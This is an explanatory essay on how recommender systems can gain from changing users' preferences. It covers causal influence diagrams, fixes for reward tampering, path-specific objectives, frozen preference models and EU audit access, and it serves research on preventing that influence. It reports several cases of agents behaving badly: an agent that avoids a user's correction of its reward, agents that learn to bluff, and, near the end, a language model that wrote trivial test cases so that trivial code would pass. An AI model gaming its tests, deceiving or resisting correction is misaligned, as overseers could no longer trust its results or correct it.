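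The reward can also be a poor guide to which versions of a recommender a company keeps. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a version that scored better on some measures of reward but did not significantly change the main engagement metrics in a live test. A company that decides by engagement would have little reason to keep that version.

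### What outsiders can find out

Most assessors don't work for the platform. The table shows what they could learn about each of the four facts by different routes.

| Route | Reward | Horizon | Retraining | Deciding metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet audit | Indirect hints | No | How quickly the feed adapts | No |
| Data donation | Indirect hints | No | How the feed changes over time | No |
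| Published ranking code | Predicted responses, sometimes their weights | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Company papers | Often in part | Often | Often | Usually |
| Public reports under EU law | Main ranking criteria | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Vetted research access under EU law | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, from test results |
| Regulators' demands under EU law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

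Sock puppets are automated accounts that follow a script, such as watching every political video the platform recommends. Researchers can test whether likes affect the feed by running two accounts that differ only in whether they like videos. An effect wouldn't show that the system is trained to increase likes, because it can use them only to predict something else, such as watch time. Sock puppets also have no preferences, so they can show that a feed becomes more extreme in response to certain behaviour, but not whether people would come to want more extreme content.

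*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proposes measures that could make such audits more systematic. One is reachability, the extent to which users can get a particular item recommended by changing their own ratings. Another, which the paper calls stability, measures how much other people's ratings can alter a user's recommendations. It concerns the stability of recommendations, not of preferences. Auditors with access to the model's internal calculations can compute these measures efficiently, and others can estimate them by observing how the system responds to different inputs. The measures show how much control users have over their feeds but do not reveal the training objective.

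In a data donation, users give researchers their own records, which people can request from platforms under EU data-protection law. Some donors also install a browser extension that records their feed. Unlike sock puppets, donors have preferences, and researchers can survey them repeatedly. But donated records, like other logs, aren't enough on their own to separate changes in the person from changes in the feed. Volunteers may also differ from other users.

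The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must state the main criteria behind their recommendations. At least once a year, they must also assess risks to public health, elections and other public interests, including how their recommenders affect those risks, and pay for an independent audit. They must publish reports on both but may remove confidential information. None of these duties explicitly requires them to publish a reward function or a training horizon.

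Under Article 40 of the Act, researchers vetted by a national authority can also request non-public data to study such risks. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, so as of December 2026 researchers have had little more than a year to use them. The rules list A/B test results as an example of data researchers may request, and these could reveal which metrics a company compares before it keeps a change. A platform can ask the authority to amend a request that would expose trade secrets, which may well include the reward function. Even access to public data, a separate right under the Act, has been contentious. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to provide it.

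Regulators have the strongest powers. They can require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender, which covers all four facts. But regulators don't have to publish the answers, so an assessor outside government may still have to infer the objective from papers, code and the behaviour of the feed.

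## Designs that remove the incentive, and what each assumes

An assessor who knows how a recommender earns reward can diagram the process and check whether the objective could reward changes in users. Designers use the same diagrams to look for objectives that could not reward such changes. Several proposals come from research on a different problem, in which an agent interferes with its own reward function, and must be adapted for recommenders.

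### Causal influence diagrams

In a causal influence diagram, square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else that matters, such as a user's opinions. A solid arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so something that changes over time gets a new node at every step.

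For diagrams with a single decision, Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that a control incentive over a variable is possible exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to a reward:

decision → … → variable → … → reward

A recommender makes many decisions in a row. To apply the test, an analyst assumes some policy for the later decisions and treats only the current decision as undecided.

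A path in a diagram does not guarantee an incentive. For example, an arrow from opinions to clicks creates no incentive to change opinions if every opinion leads to the same number of clicks. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses diagrams only to rule incentives out.

The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues applies the test to a recommender that earns reward from clicks. The recommender might earn more if it could choose the user's original opinions, but no arrow leads from its decision to those opinions. Only the clicks and the opinions that the posts have influenced lie on a path from decision to reward. The designers want the recommender to have an incentive to influence clicks but not opinions. The diagram does not show which incentive is stronger.

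Researchers still use this test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, and finds that an agent can bring something about intentionally only if the same kind of path exists. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which each action earns an immediate reward and an overseer's approval, but no credit for later rewards. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards, while an agent trained with *MONA* has one only over the next state and the reward and approval for its current action. Like other myopic objectives, this may still leave an incentive to change preferences within that step.

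### The path through a user's preferences

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with a diagram that many engineers might draw, containing only recommendations, a record of the user's responses, and rewards calculated from that record. Every path from a recommendation to a reward runs through the record, so the diagram shows no apparent problem.

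They then show what is missing. Two students click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she is interested in politics and the other because his friends are in the cover photos. Their records are identical. If the recommender now suggests an article on federal politics, the first student is more likely to click. Something outside the record therefore affects what happens next, and the diagram needs a node for it. Kasirzadeh and Evans add the user's hidden preferences, with an arrow from each recommendation to the preferences that follow. The new diagram has two kinds of path:

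recommendation → record of clicks → reward

recommendation → preferences → later record of clicks → later reward

The second path makes a control incentive over preferences possible. An assessor working from the first diagram would have ruled it out, so the test's reliability depends on the diagram's accuracy. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* warns that the right nodes and arrows are often ambiguous, partly because nobody knows where the boundary lies between a person's preferences and their beliefs.

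### Fixes for reward tampering

Reward tampering means that an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing its task. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

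One fix is to judge the future by the current reward function. Let Θₖ stand for the settings of the reward function at the present step *k*, and R(S; Θ) for the reward that a state S earns under settings Θ. A standard agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

and so gains by changing the later settings. The fix replaces every later Θ with the present one:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

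The agent's next actions depend on how it plans. If it considers how a later correction would change its behaviour, it has a reason to prevent the correction. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its present reward function will guide all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or to seek out the special squares. The agent then collects diamonds once the user corrects its reward function.

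Another fix is to have the agent learn directly what the user intends. The intention is fixed and hidden, and the agent treats the user's feedback as evidence of it. In the grid, the agent visits the user as soon as possible. This works only if the designer has correctly specified how feedback relates to intention. The agent may also seek information in unwelcome ways, such as the forceful interrogation that Everitt and colleagues mention.

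A counterfactual reward uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed some safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have rewarded collecting diamonds, so it collects them. It can't gain by influencing the user, because the reward depends on what would have happened without that influence. But it may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

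The proofs rest on three assumptions:

- the reward function does not directly affect anything else in the environment
- it carries no information about how the environment will develop
- the reward at each step depends only on the state, not on later versions of the reward function

An agent that ignores future updates does not need the second assumption. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the intended task is fixed and leave side effects for later work.

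### Why most of the fixes do not transfer

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a user is part of a recommender's environment, not its reward function. The user's reaction determines whether a recommendation is rewarded, but the reward function itself is typically a short rule, such as one point per click, which the recommender does not change. A system that changes someone's tastes changes how the environment responds to its actions, which they call "transition tampering".

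They identify two further differences. In the grid, the user's intention stays the same whatever the agent does, but a recommender can change the preferences it is supposed to serve. The fixes also work only if the hidden intention has no effect on later states, but a recommender's state is a record of clicks, which depend on preferences. Removing the clicks from the state would meet this condition, but the system could no longer learn what anyone likes.

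Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that three designs do not transfer to recommender systems: the agent that plans for updates, direct learning and counterfactual rewards. They think the agent that ignores updates could be adapted, because it does not need the assumption violated by clicks.

Farquhar and colleagues present counterfactual rewards, current reward functions and frozen preference models as special cases of their path-specific objectives. This seems to conflict with Kasirzadeh and Evans, who say that copying such a design unchanged would fail in a recommender. They disagree less than it seems, because Farquhar and colleagues note that the work on counterfactual rewards assumes that the protected state cannot directly influence the rest of the environment, and in a recommender it can. If engineers freeze the rule "one point per click", for example, the recommender can still earn more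 points by changing users' preferences, because those preferences affect what users click. To remove the incentive, the engineers have to hold preferences fixed wherever they affect the reward, including through clicks and return visits. Path-specific objectives do this, but they require engineers to work out how users with unchanged preferences would have behaved.

Stability is also a safer assumption for a reward function than for a person's preferences. A robot carrying rocks is unlikely to rewrite its own code by accident, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that assuming stability may be reasonable for systems that engineers can isolate. A recommender can't be isolated from the user's preferences because it has to show things to the user to do its work.

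### When the intended preference can change

Adding an arrow from the agent's actions to the user's true preferences shows what happens to each fix when those preferences are not fixed. Direct learning suffers most. A recommender rewarded for satisfying whatever the user truly wants at the time could gain by making the user want something easier to supply:

recommendation → true preferences → reward

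An agent that accounts for future updates to its reward function when it plans has a different reason to interfere with users' tastes. If those tastes change, engineers will update the reward function, and the agent's later actions will serve a different goal. The agent can prevent this by keeping users' tastes as they are, for example by never showing them anything that might broaden their interests.

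An agent that ignores updates has neither incentive, although its behaviour may change abruptly when an update arrives. A counterfactual reward also removes both incentives if it uses the preferences the user would have had under the safe policy. For a recommender, the designer has to predict how someone's tastes would have developed, which is more than in the grid, where the designer only had to predict what the user would say.

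This comparison covers only deliberate influence. To call any of the surviving designs safe, an analyst must also assume stability, which does not hold in general. A post can distress someone or teach them something dangerous regardless of why the system chose it.

### Frozen preference models

Kasirzadeh and Evans consider the frozen preference model a possible adaptation. It rewards a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. With this change, the influenced opinions in the 2021 diagram by Everitt and colleagues no longer lead to the reward. The recommender still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts that suit the user.

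If the model is trained on ordinary browsing sessions, it may learn that people who have seen one post about pandas click on the next. A recommender rewarded according to the model's predictions would then have the old incentive again. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how often users would click each post if they saw it on its own. In the panda example from the first section, that is 40% for any panda post and 50% for any cat post, so the recommender shows cats.

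The model also becomes outdated. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the platform and clicks on political posts whenever they appear. The recommender still shows few of them, because its reward comes from a model of the user from before that interest developed. If the model puts the chance of a click at 10% for politics and 30% for sport, the recommender ranks sport higher even after the true chance for politics has reached 50%.

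Refreshing the model solves this problem but creates another. Clicks alone do not show whether a user's new interest came from an election or from the feed, so the refreshed model includes changes from both sources. Suppose that ordinary use raises someone's interest in sport by two percentage points a month. Each monthly refresh makes the higher level the new baseline, so after a year the interest has grown by 24 points without any objective having rewarded the change. Each refresh also fits the recommendations to the increased interest, which is a problem if the increase is harmful.

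Carroll and colleagues (2024) add that serving someone's initial preferences can be bad for them even when the model is accurate. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers freeze his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest by chance, the system would draw him back in. Periodic retraining may not help, because Bob may say each time that he wants to stay as he is.

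Frozen preferences can also lead a system to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then dislikes the life and rates every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it is succeeding by his original preferences. The frozen reward function doesn't reward the assistant for changing his preferences, but it also gives the assistant no reason to avoid changing them as a side effect of making him a poet.

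### Path-specific objectives

A path-specific objective gives an agent credit for the effects of its action along only some paths in the diagram. Farquhar and colleagues divide the environment into a protected state Z, such as preferences, and the rest, S. They remove every arrow through which the present action could affect Z, whether directly or through S. To calculate the reward, they give Z the values it would have had after a default action.

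Let *a* be the action under consideration, *ā* the default action and *U* the total reward, with later actions following a given policy in both cases. Z(a) is how the protected state develops after *a*, and Z(ā) is how it develops after the default. Then

ordinary score of *a* = expected U(a, Z(a))

path-specific score of *a* = expected U(a, Z(ā))

The only difference is in the second term. The action still affects everything else, but the protected state develops as if the agent had taken the default action. Strictly, the path-specific effect is the gain over the default, U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā)). The amount subtracted is the same for every action, so omitting it does not change which action is best.

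In the two-step panda example, pandas score higher than cats under the ordinary objective, with 0.8 expected clicks to 0.75. If the protected state is the user's interest in pandas, and the default is that this interest doesn't grow, the recommender still gets credit for keeping the user on the site but not for increasing their interest in pandas. Starting with pandas then yields 0.4 expected clicks from the first post. The user stays for a second post 40% of the time, and the best choice for that post is cats, which get a click half the time. The total is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, while showing cats twice still yields 0.75. Over five steps, starting with pandas and then showing cats yields about 0.78, and showing only cats yields about 0.97.

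Real users can still come to love pandas, and a system that encouraged this would still get more clicks. The agent doesn't pursue those clicks, because it is trained with a deliberately false causal model. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* therefore describes the approach as hiding the incentive. Removing the incentive would mean changing what the system can do, or penalising influence enough to outweigh the gain.

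### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream is worth only 1 by the time it arrives. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the short path.

The person's position is the protected state, and the agent scores its options with that position fixed at its current value. Pushing the person and then taking the short path scores 0, because the person still blocks that path in the calculation. The long path scores 1, so the agent takes it.

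They also tested an agent that takes a random action 10% of the time. It occasionally pushes the person by accident. The person's present position is then the river, and the agent takes the short path. To count the harm, Farquhar and colleagues subtract 11 for each push, in a score that plays no part in the agent's training:

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average after counting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
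| Standard | Pushes the person, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random slips | Usually takes the long path, but the short one after an accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The designers intend the path-specific agent to earn a low reward, because the reward leaves out something they care about. With random slips, the agent averages more than 1 only because it sometimes benefits from an accident. The difference between its two scores implies about one push in every 20 runs (0.53 / 11 ≈ 0.05).

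In such a simple case, the designers could have penalised pushing directly, but they can't do that for a subtle state such as preferences. The good result also depends on stability, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to push anyone seldom does. If the long path were so narrow that walking it usually knocked someone into the water, an agent with the same objective would choose it just as readily.

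A recommender that behaved in the same way would respond to changes it had caused by accident. If its recommendations happened to make someone obsessed with gambling videos, it would take the obsession as given when choosing what to recommend next, and show more of them. Farquhar and colleagues consider this responsiveness often desirable, as it would be for a new interest in jazz, but it could prolong an accidental harm such as the gambling obsession.

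### Estimating the default

The formula requires a value for Z(ā), which nobody observes if the agent does something else. Farquhar and colleagues propose three ways to estimate it:

| Estimate | Value given to the protected state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What it would become under a trusted policy | Designers can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | What a rule for its usual development predicts | Designers know how it tends to change |
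| Fixed state | Its present or initial value | Designers can record it and expect little change |

In the earlier invented example, the group's political share of clicks would stay at 20% for six months under a fixed state, but rise to 30% under a policy baseline with random recommendations. A recommender scored with the policy baseline could adapt to an election without being rewarded for making people more political than the random feed would.

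In all three designs, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is choosing. If engineers estimated a user's "default" preferences from clicks made after the recommendation, the recommendation could again affect the reward through the estimate. Similarly, letting the protected state develop as it really does under the agent's own policy restores the ordinary objective.

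Even an inaccurate estimate does not bring the incentive back if it meets this condition. The drawback is that the recommender serves hypothetical users, such as one who never developed an interest in politics. In the recommender simulation, calculating the estimates added less than 15% to the training time in every version, but on a real platform, the designers would first have to infer users' preferences and how they change.

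Farquhar and colleagues also treat context swapping as a rough version of the policy baseline. It weakens the incentive without removing it, because each recommender eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced. The estimate also gets worse as the copies become less alike.

### Why experiments cannot settle the value

A platform could try to measure Z(ā) by giving some users the default recommendation. This is enough when the objective covers only one step. When it covers several, no experiment can in general determine the path-specific effect, because some variables affect the reward both through the protected state and by other routes.

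Whether the user clicks on the first recommendation is such a variable. A click can lead to more visits and can also create a new interest, but the system is allowed credit only for the visits. The formula therefore needs two values for the same user: whether they click after the actual recommendation, which is used to calculate the visits, and whether they would click after the default one, which is used to calculate the interest. Only one of these can be observed, because each user receives only one first recommendation.

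In an invented example, a platform compares a chess video with its default, a news video. Half of the users would click on the chess video if shown it, and half would click on the news video if shown that. Anyone who clicks becomes more interested in videos, and the platform later earns 1 from each user who both clicked and became more interested. The path-specific score for chess is the share of users who would click on the chess video and would become more interested if shown the news video. If the same users would click on either video, the score is 0.5. If the users who would click on chess are exactly those who would not click on news, no user meets both conditions and the score is 0. An experiment would find an average reward of 0.5 for each video in both cases, so it can't determine the score, however many users take part.

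A simulator avoids the problem because it can run the same simulated user twice with the same random numbers, once for each video. Outside a simulator, designers need further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues expect that mild assumptions would, in some cases, at least put limits on the effect. Either way, a good score depends on a model of users that experiments can only partly test.

### What the agent can no longer do

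Removing a path also removes credit for good influence. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, a defender who is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent then decides whether to attack. The defender earns 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. A standard agent learns to bluff by defending even when it is weak. When training removes the path through the opponent's decision, only the 1 point depends on the agent's choice, so it learns to retreat when weak.

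In the other game, the agent sees a number that its partner has to guess, and can earn reward only through the partner's guess. If that path is removed, all the agent's messages score the same, so it learns nothing. A language-learning app would have a similar problem if its designers protected everything that lessons change in a learner.

Sahbane and colleagues compared this with a shield, a monitor that checks each new policy and rejects deceptive ones. The shielded agent learned the best honest policy in both games. But the shield needs a definition of deception, and in these experiments it checked every possible situation. A shield that protected user preferences would need a definition of a bad preference change, which path-specific objectives are meant to make unnecessary.

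Designers can limit the loss by protecting only some of a user's traits. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, protected users' interests but let the system influence their loyalty. This works only if the traits can be separated. If people become loyal to a service mainly by acquiring a taste for what it offers, building loyalty will still change their tastes.

Instability affects the designs differently:

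| Design | What it assumes | If preferences are unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, planning for updates | The user's true preferences are fixed | Side effects continue, and the agent may also try to prevent changes that would lead to an update |
| Direct learning | The agent cannot change what the user truly wants | If the reward follows the changed preferences, the incentive to change them returns |
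| Counterfactual reward | Designers can predict users' preferences under a safe policy and keep actual preferences from affecting the reward | Side effects continue, and the reward reflects preferences that users no longer have |
| Frozen preference model, never refreshed | The model captures the original preferences, and these change little | Users change while the recommendations keep serving their old tastes |
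| Frozen preference model, refreshed | Changes between refreshes are harmless | Each refresh accepts the latest change as the new standard |
| Path-specific objective | The diagram is right, designers can measure the protected state, and the default does not depend on the agent's action | Side effects continue, as they did in the recommender simulation with all three estimates |

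## Can reward-modification incentives be treated as avoidable?

A reward-modification incentive is a control incentive over whatever determines an agent's later reward, which for a recommender is mainly the user's preferences. Calling this incentive avoidable may mean that designers can build a recommender without it, or that a recommender built without it will not influence its users harmfully. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second.

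### Four combinations

Designers can remove the reward-modification incentive from a training objective. A recommender that picks items at random has no such incentive, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that one with a path-specific objective doesn't either.

Whether users are then safe depends on stability. The examples in this table are invented:

| | Preferences are stable | Preferences are unstable |
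|---|---|---|
| Incentive present | A video app rewarded for return visits finds a rare sequence of clips that creates a gambling habit. Other sequences do no harm. | A video app rewarded for return visits promotes gambling clips to create a habit, and even occasional clips create it in many users. |
| Incentive removed | A music service scored by listeners' original tastes sometimes broadens those tastes but rarely harms anyone. | A news app scored by readers' original interests shows them the posts they find most gripping, and these posts also radicalise them. |

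Preferences can be stable and still manipulable, like the puzzle box. Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 clips, and the gambling habit only forms when someone sees three particular clips back to back in the right order. Three clips chosen at random would match that sequence once in a billion times. If 200 million people each watch 100 random clips a day, the sequence will come up about 20 times a day. That harms very few people, but a recommender with an incentive to create the habit could learn from those cases and show the sequence to everyone. Removing the incentive would prevent nearly all the harm.

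If preferences are unstable, removing the incentive to change them may reduce the harm without preventing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns that even myopic recommenders can systematically shift preferences in undesirable ways.

Nobody has established which column real platforms belong in. For YouTube, Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared bots that followed real users' choices with bots that followed recommendations by a fixed rule. They conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect. This is evidence against the view that YouTube steers people towards partisan videos, but it doesn't show that their preferences are stable. The bots had no preferences to change, and the real users may have acquired some of theirs from YouTube earlier.

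### Incentivised side effects

Side effects can occur as regularly as the effects of a deliberate strategy. The news app in the table is based on the radicalisation example by Farquhar and colleagues, who call such effects "incentivized side-effects". The objective rewards the behaviour that causes these effects, but not the effects themselves.

Suppose that 1% of all posts radicalise a certain reader, but half of the posts this reader finds most interesting do. A random feed would be 1% radicalising posts, and a recommender that always found the most interesting posts would show 50%. One that found them 60% of the time and otherwise chose at random would show about 30%. Better predictions would therefore radicalise the reader faster, even though the recommender got no reward for changing the reader.

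Such a connection is called mutual information, meaning that knowing one variable gives you information about another. Here, learning that a post is among the most interesting raises the chance that it radicalises the reader from 1% to 50%. A path-specific objective doesn't remove this connection, because the recommender still earns reward for interesting posts. Designers could penalise radicalising posts directly, but only if they could define radicalisation.

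### When two changes always happen together

Mutual information can also prevent designers from removing the incentive properly. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman describe an algorithm that chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game and earns reward when they buy items. It can match a newcomer with a skilled player who carries an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, blames the loss on the weapon and buys one. To remove the incentive, designers could reward the algorithm for what players would buy if they still ranked the weapons as they did before the match.

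This works if the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy sword that costs more but is no better. Both opponents teach the newcomer that swords are useful. With the original ranking, the newcomer would buy the cheaper sword either way, so the algorithm gains nothing by promoting the flashy one.

It may fail if the expensive weapon is a mace. A newcomer who loses to a mace starts to learn how to use one and also comes to overrate it. The algorithm needs to predict the purchases of a player who has learned to use a mace but still ranks the weapons as before, and its data include no such player. The data therefore can't show whether players buy maces because they overrate them or because they know how to use them. If the algorithm attributes the purchases to knowing how to use a mace, restoring the original ranking doesn't change its predictions, and it continues to promote the mace.

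Unusual players could provide the missing data, but they may mislead the algorithm. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm might then apply what it learned from the artist to all players.

The same problem could arise with videos about a conspiracy theory. They may change viewers' beliefs and also teach them names and terms that make further videos easier to follow. If designers protect only the beliefs, a model that attributes later clicks to familiarity with the topic will still favour these videos. Journalists who report on the theory know the terms without holding the beliefs, but they are not typical viewers. Even if the causal diagram is correct, an assessor therefore needs to check what the trained model predicts for people who know the subject but have not changed their minds.

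In the comments on *Counterfactual control incentives*, the researchers who proposed the method wrote that they had renamed the control incentive "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it more clearly from side effects. Armstrong considered the problem more dangerous than ordinary side effects because the agent can learn to act as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

Another commenter suggested protecting the newcomer's knowledge as well as their ranking. That would help in this case, but protecting each additional variable makes the algorithm less able to increase purchases. The commenter pointed out that choosing opponents at random would be simpler. For a recommender, the equivalent is a random feed, which also has side effects.

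### Eight objectives for a changing person

Even if designers can remove the incentive, they still have to decide which version of a changing user the recommender should serve. Carroll and colleagues study this choice with an extension of the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. In the standard model, an action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function evaluates the result. In their dynamic reward Markov decision process, the action can also change the person's cognitive state θ:

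(sₜ, θₜ) and action aₜ → (sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)

Each θ has its own reward function, so two versions of a person can evaluate the same event differently. An objective has to specify whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight:

- **Real-time reward** uses the user's current preferences at every step. A recommender that maximises total clicks does this, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.
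- **Final reward** uses the user's preferences at the end to judge everything that happened. Training a chatbot on people's ratings is similar, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them.
- **Initial reward** uses the preferences the user started with, as a frozen preference model does.
- **Natural-shift reward** uses the preferences the user would have had at each step if the system had done nothing.
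- **Constrained real-time reward** uses current preferences, but allows only policies under which preferences develop exactly as they would if the system did nothing.
- **Myopic reward** uses current preferences and counts only the next step.
- **Privileged reward** uses one set of preferences that the designers consider correct, such as those of a well-informed version of the user.
- **Unambiguously desirable reward** allows only policies that every version of the user rates at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these, it selects one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

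Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each objective for several small examples. The table shows three: Bob, who can become a conspiracy theorist; the unhappy poet; and the reader whose trust clickbait destroys. Bob and the reader start with their original preferences.

| Objective | Bob | Poet | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
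| Final | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen version | Depends on the chosen version | Depends on the chosen version |
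| Unambiguously desirable | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Apart from privileged reward, only the constrained and the unambiguously desirable objectives avoid converting Bob, making the poet unhappy, and showing the reader clickbait. In these examples, they always take the default action, such as showing the reader news. Privileged reward can also avoid these outcomes, but only if the designers trust Bob's original self, the poet after he has become unhappy, and the reader after clickbait has disillusioned them. Always trusting the original person would therefore fail for the poet and the reader.

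### How original preferences can defeat themselves

An assistant that serves the poet's original ambition also makes him lose it. Natural-shift reward doesn't prevent this, because his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones. If the assistant did nothing, he would never become a poet and would keep his ambition.

Serving a reader's original preferences can be worse for the reader than maximising engagement. In the earlier five-step example, opening with clickbait lowered total engagement because the reader lost trust. A recommender that uses the reader's original preferences scores clickbait at 3 and news at 2 every time. The loss of trust no longer lowers its score, so it shows only clickbait.

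Protecting a preference removes a recommender's incentive to preserve it as well as its incentive to exploit it. This supports the decision by Farquhar and colleagues to leave loyalty unprotected in their simulation, because a recommender that loses clicks when users leave has an incentive to treat them well. But it would also have an incentive to make them dependent on the platform.

### Why the strictest objectives permit so little

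Constrained real-time reward rules out nearly everything a recommender could do, because almost any recommendation might change how someone's preferences develop. Unambiguous desirability allows some influence but gives every version of the user a veto. If ten versions each independently had a 90% chance of approving a policy, all ten would approve it only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and 50 versions would all approve it only 0.5% of the time. Versions of the same person probably agree more often than independent judges would, but one strong disagreement is enough to block a policy.

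Doing nothing always passes, because it is the baseline the rule compares policies against. A feed has to show something, so its baseline is whatever default the designers chose, and that default passes regardless of its side effects. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no other policy passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

A policy can pass this test and still leave a person less satisfied with his situation. In another example by Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. This policy passes the test because every version of Charlie rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. But his rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5, because he now worries about water and still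 misses his target. An assistant optimizing real-time reward would not have influenced him.

Kanwal and Tran agree that following unambiguous desirability would probably often mean inaction. They regard influence on preferences as "neither bad nor avoidable" and propose limiting it. They also argue that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, so a weather app that people check briefly could meet a lower standard than a feed they watch for hours.

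A designer could also try to give some weight to a person's past, present and expected future selves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites Pettigrew's proposal to combine the values of all three, and notes that a system which learns only from past preferences gives future selves no weight. The paper suggests that updating the model of a user's values quickly could partly prevent the system from locking in old values. However, faster updates would also incorporate changes the system itself had caused.

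The example of Bob shows how much depends on the weights. If his original self has weight *w* and his converted self has the rest, the earlier ratings give these scores per step:

show conspiracy theories: −100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w

do nothing: 10w − 100(1 − w) = 110w − 100

Showing Bob conspiracy theories scores higher if *w*, the weight on his original self, is below about 0.65, so equal weights would favor converting him. The personal trainer example has the same numbers, so equal weights would also favor the nudge, while a weight of 0.7 on the original self would rule out both. No rule that uses only these numbers can allow the trainer's nudge and still leave Bob alone.

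### Where the disagreement is about words

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy changes how preferences develop, even as a side effect. That is not enough for what Farquhar and colleagues call a control incentive. With initial reward, the assistant that encourages the poet has an influence incentive but no control incentive over his preferences. The same is true of a recommender if every optimal policy radicalises people as a side effect.

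The two groups can therefore predict the same behaviour but disagree about whether the incentive has been removed. Carroll and colleagues write that initial reward removes "direct" influence incentives. Reward-modification incentives are avoidable in that narrower sense, at least where designers can estimate unchanged preferences correctly. In the broader sense, designers can avoid them only by finding an objective whose best policies leave preferences to develop as they would have anyway.

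They also disagree about whether side effects are usually harmless, a question that definitions can't settle. Carroll and colleagues doubt that they are, and chose the broader definition partly for that reason. Farquhar and colleagues expect the answer to differ between systems. Experiments on real users could narrow this disagreement.

Experiments alone could not show which changes in preferences are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues assume that designers know every version's reward function and how the versions change, and still find no objective that works well in every case. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds that a system should follow some changes in people's moral judgements and ignore others, and that telling them apart requires knowing what caused them. Someone's later answers are the better guide if they changed because the person gradually worked out what they think, but training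 should treat random fluctuation as noise.

### What removing the incentive still achieves

These objections don't make the incentive harmless. The recommender built by Kasirzadeh and Evans gave up clicks to polarise its users, which would have earned it no extra reward if its objective had held preferences fixed. In the drift simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, removing the incentive at least slowed the change in users' preferences.

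Removing the incentive also makes tests more informative. A recommender with the incentive can earn reward from any change in users that raises engagement, including changes no assessor has thought to measure. Once the incentive is gone, training no longer rewards a strategy for changing users, though the remaining side effects may still be serious.

*MONA*, the training method that replaces credit for later rewards with an overseer's approval, has been tested on language models. In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that trivial code would pass. A model trained with *MONA* earned less measured reward, but its code did much better on independent, high-quality tests.

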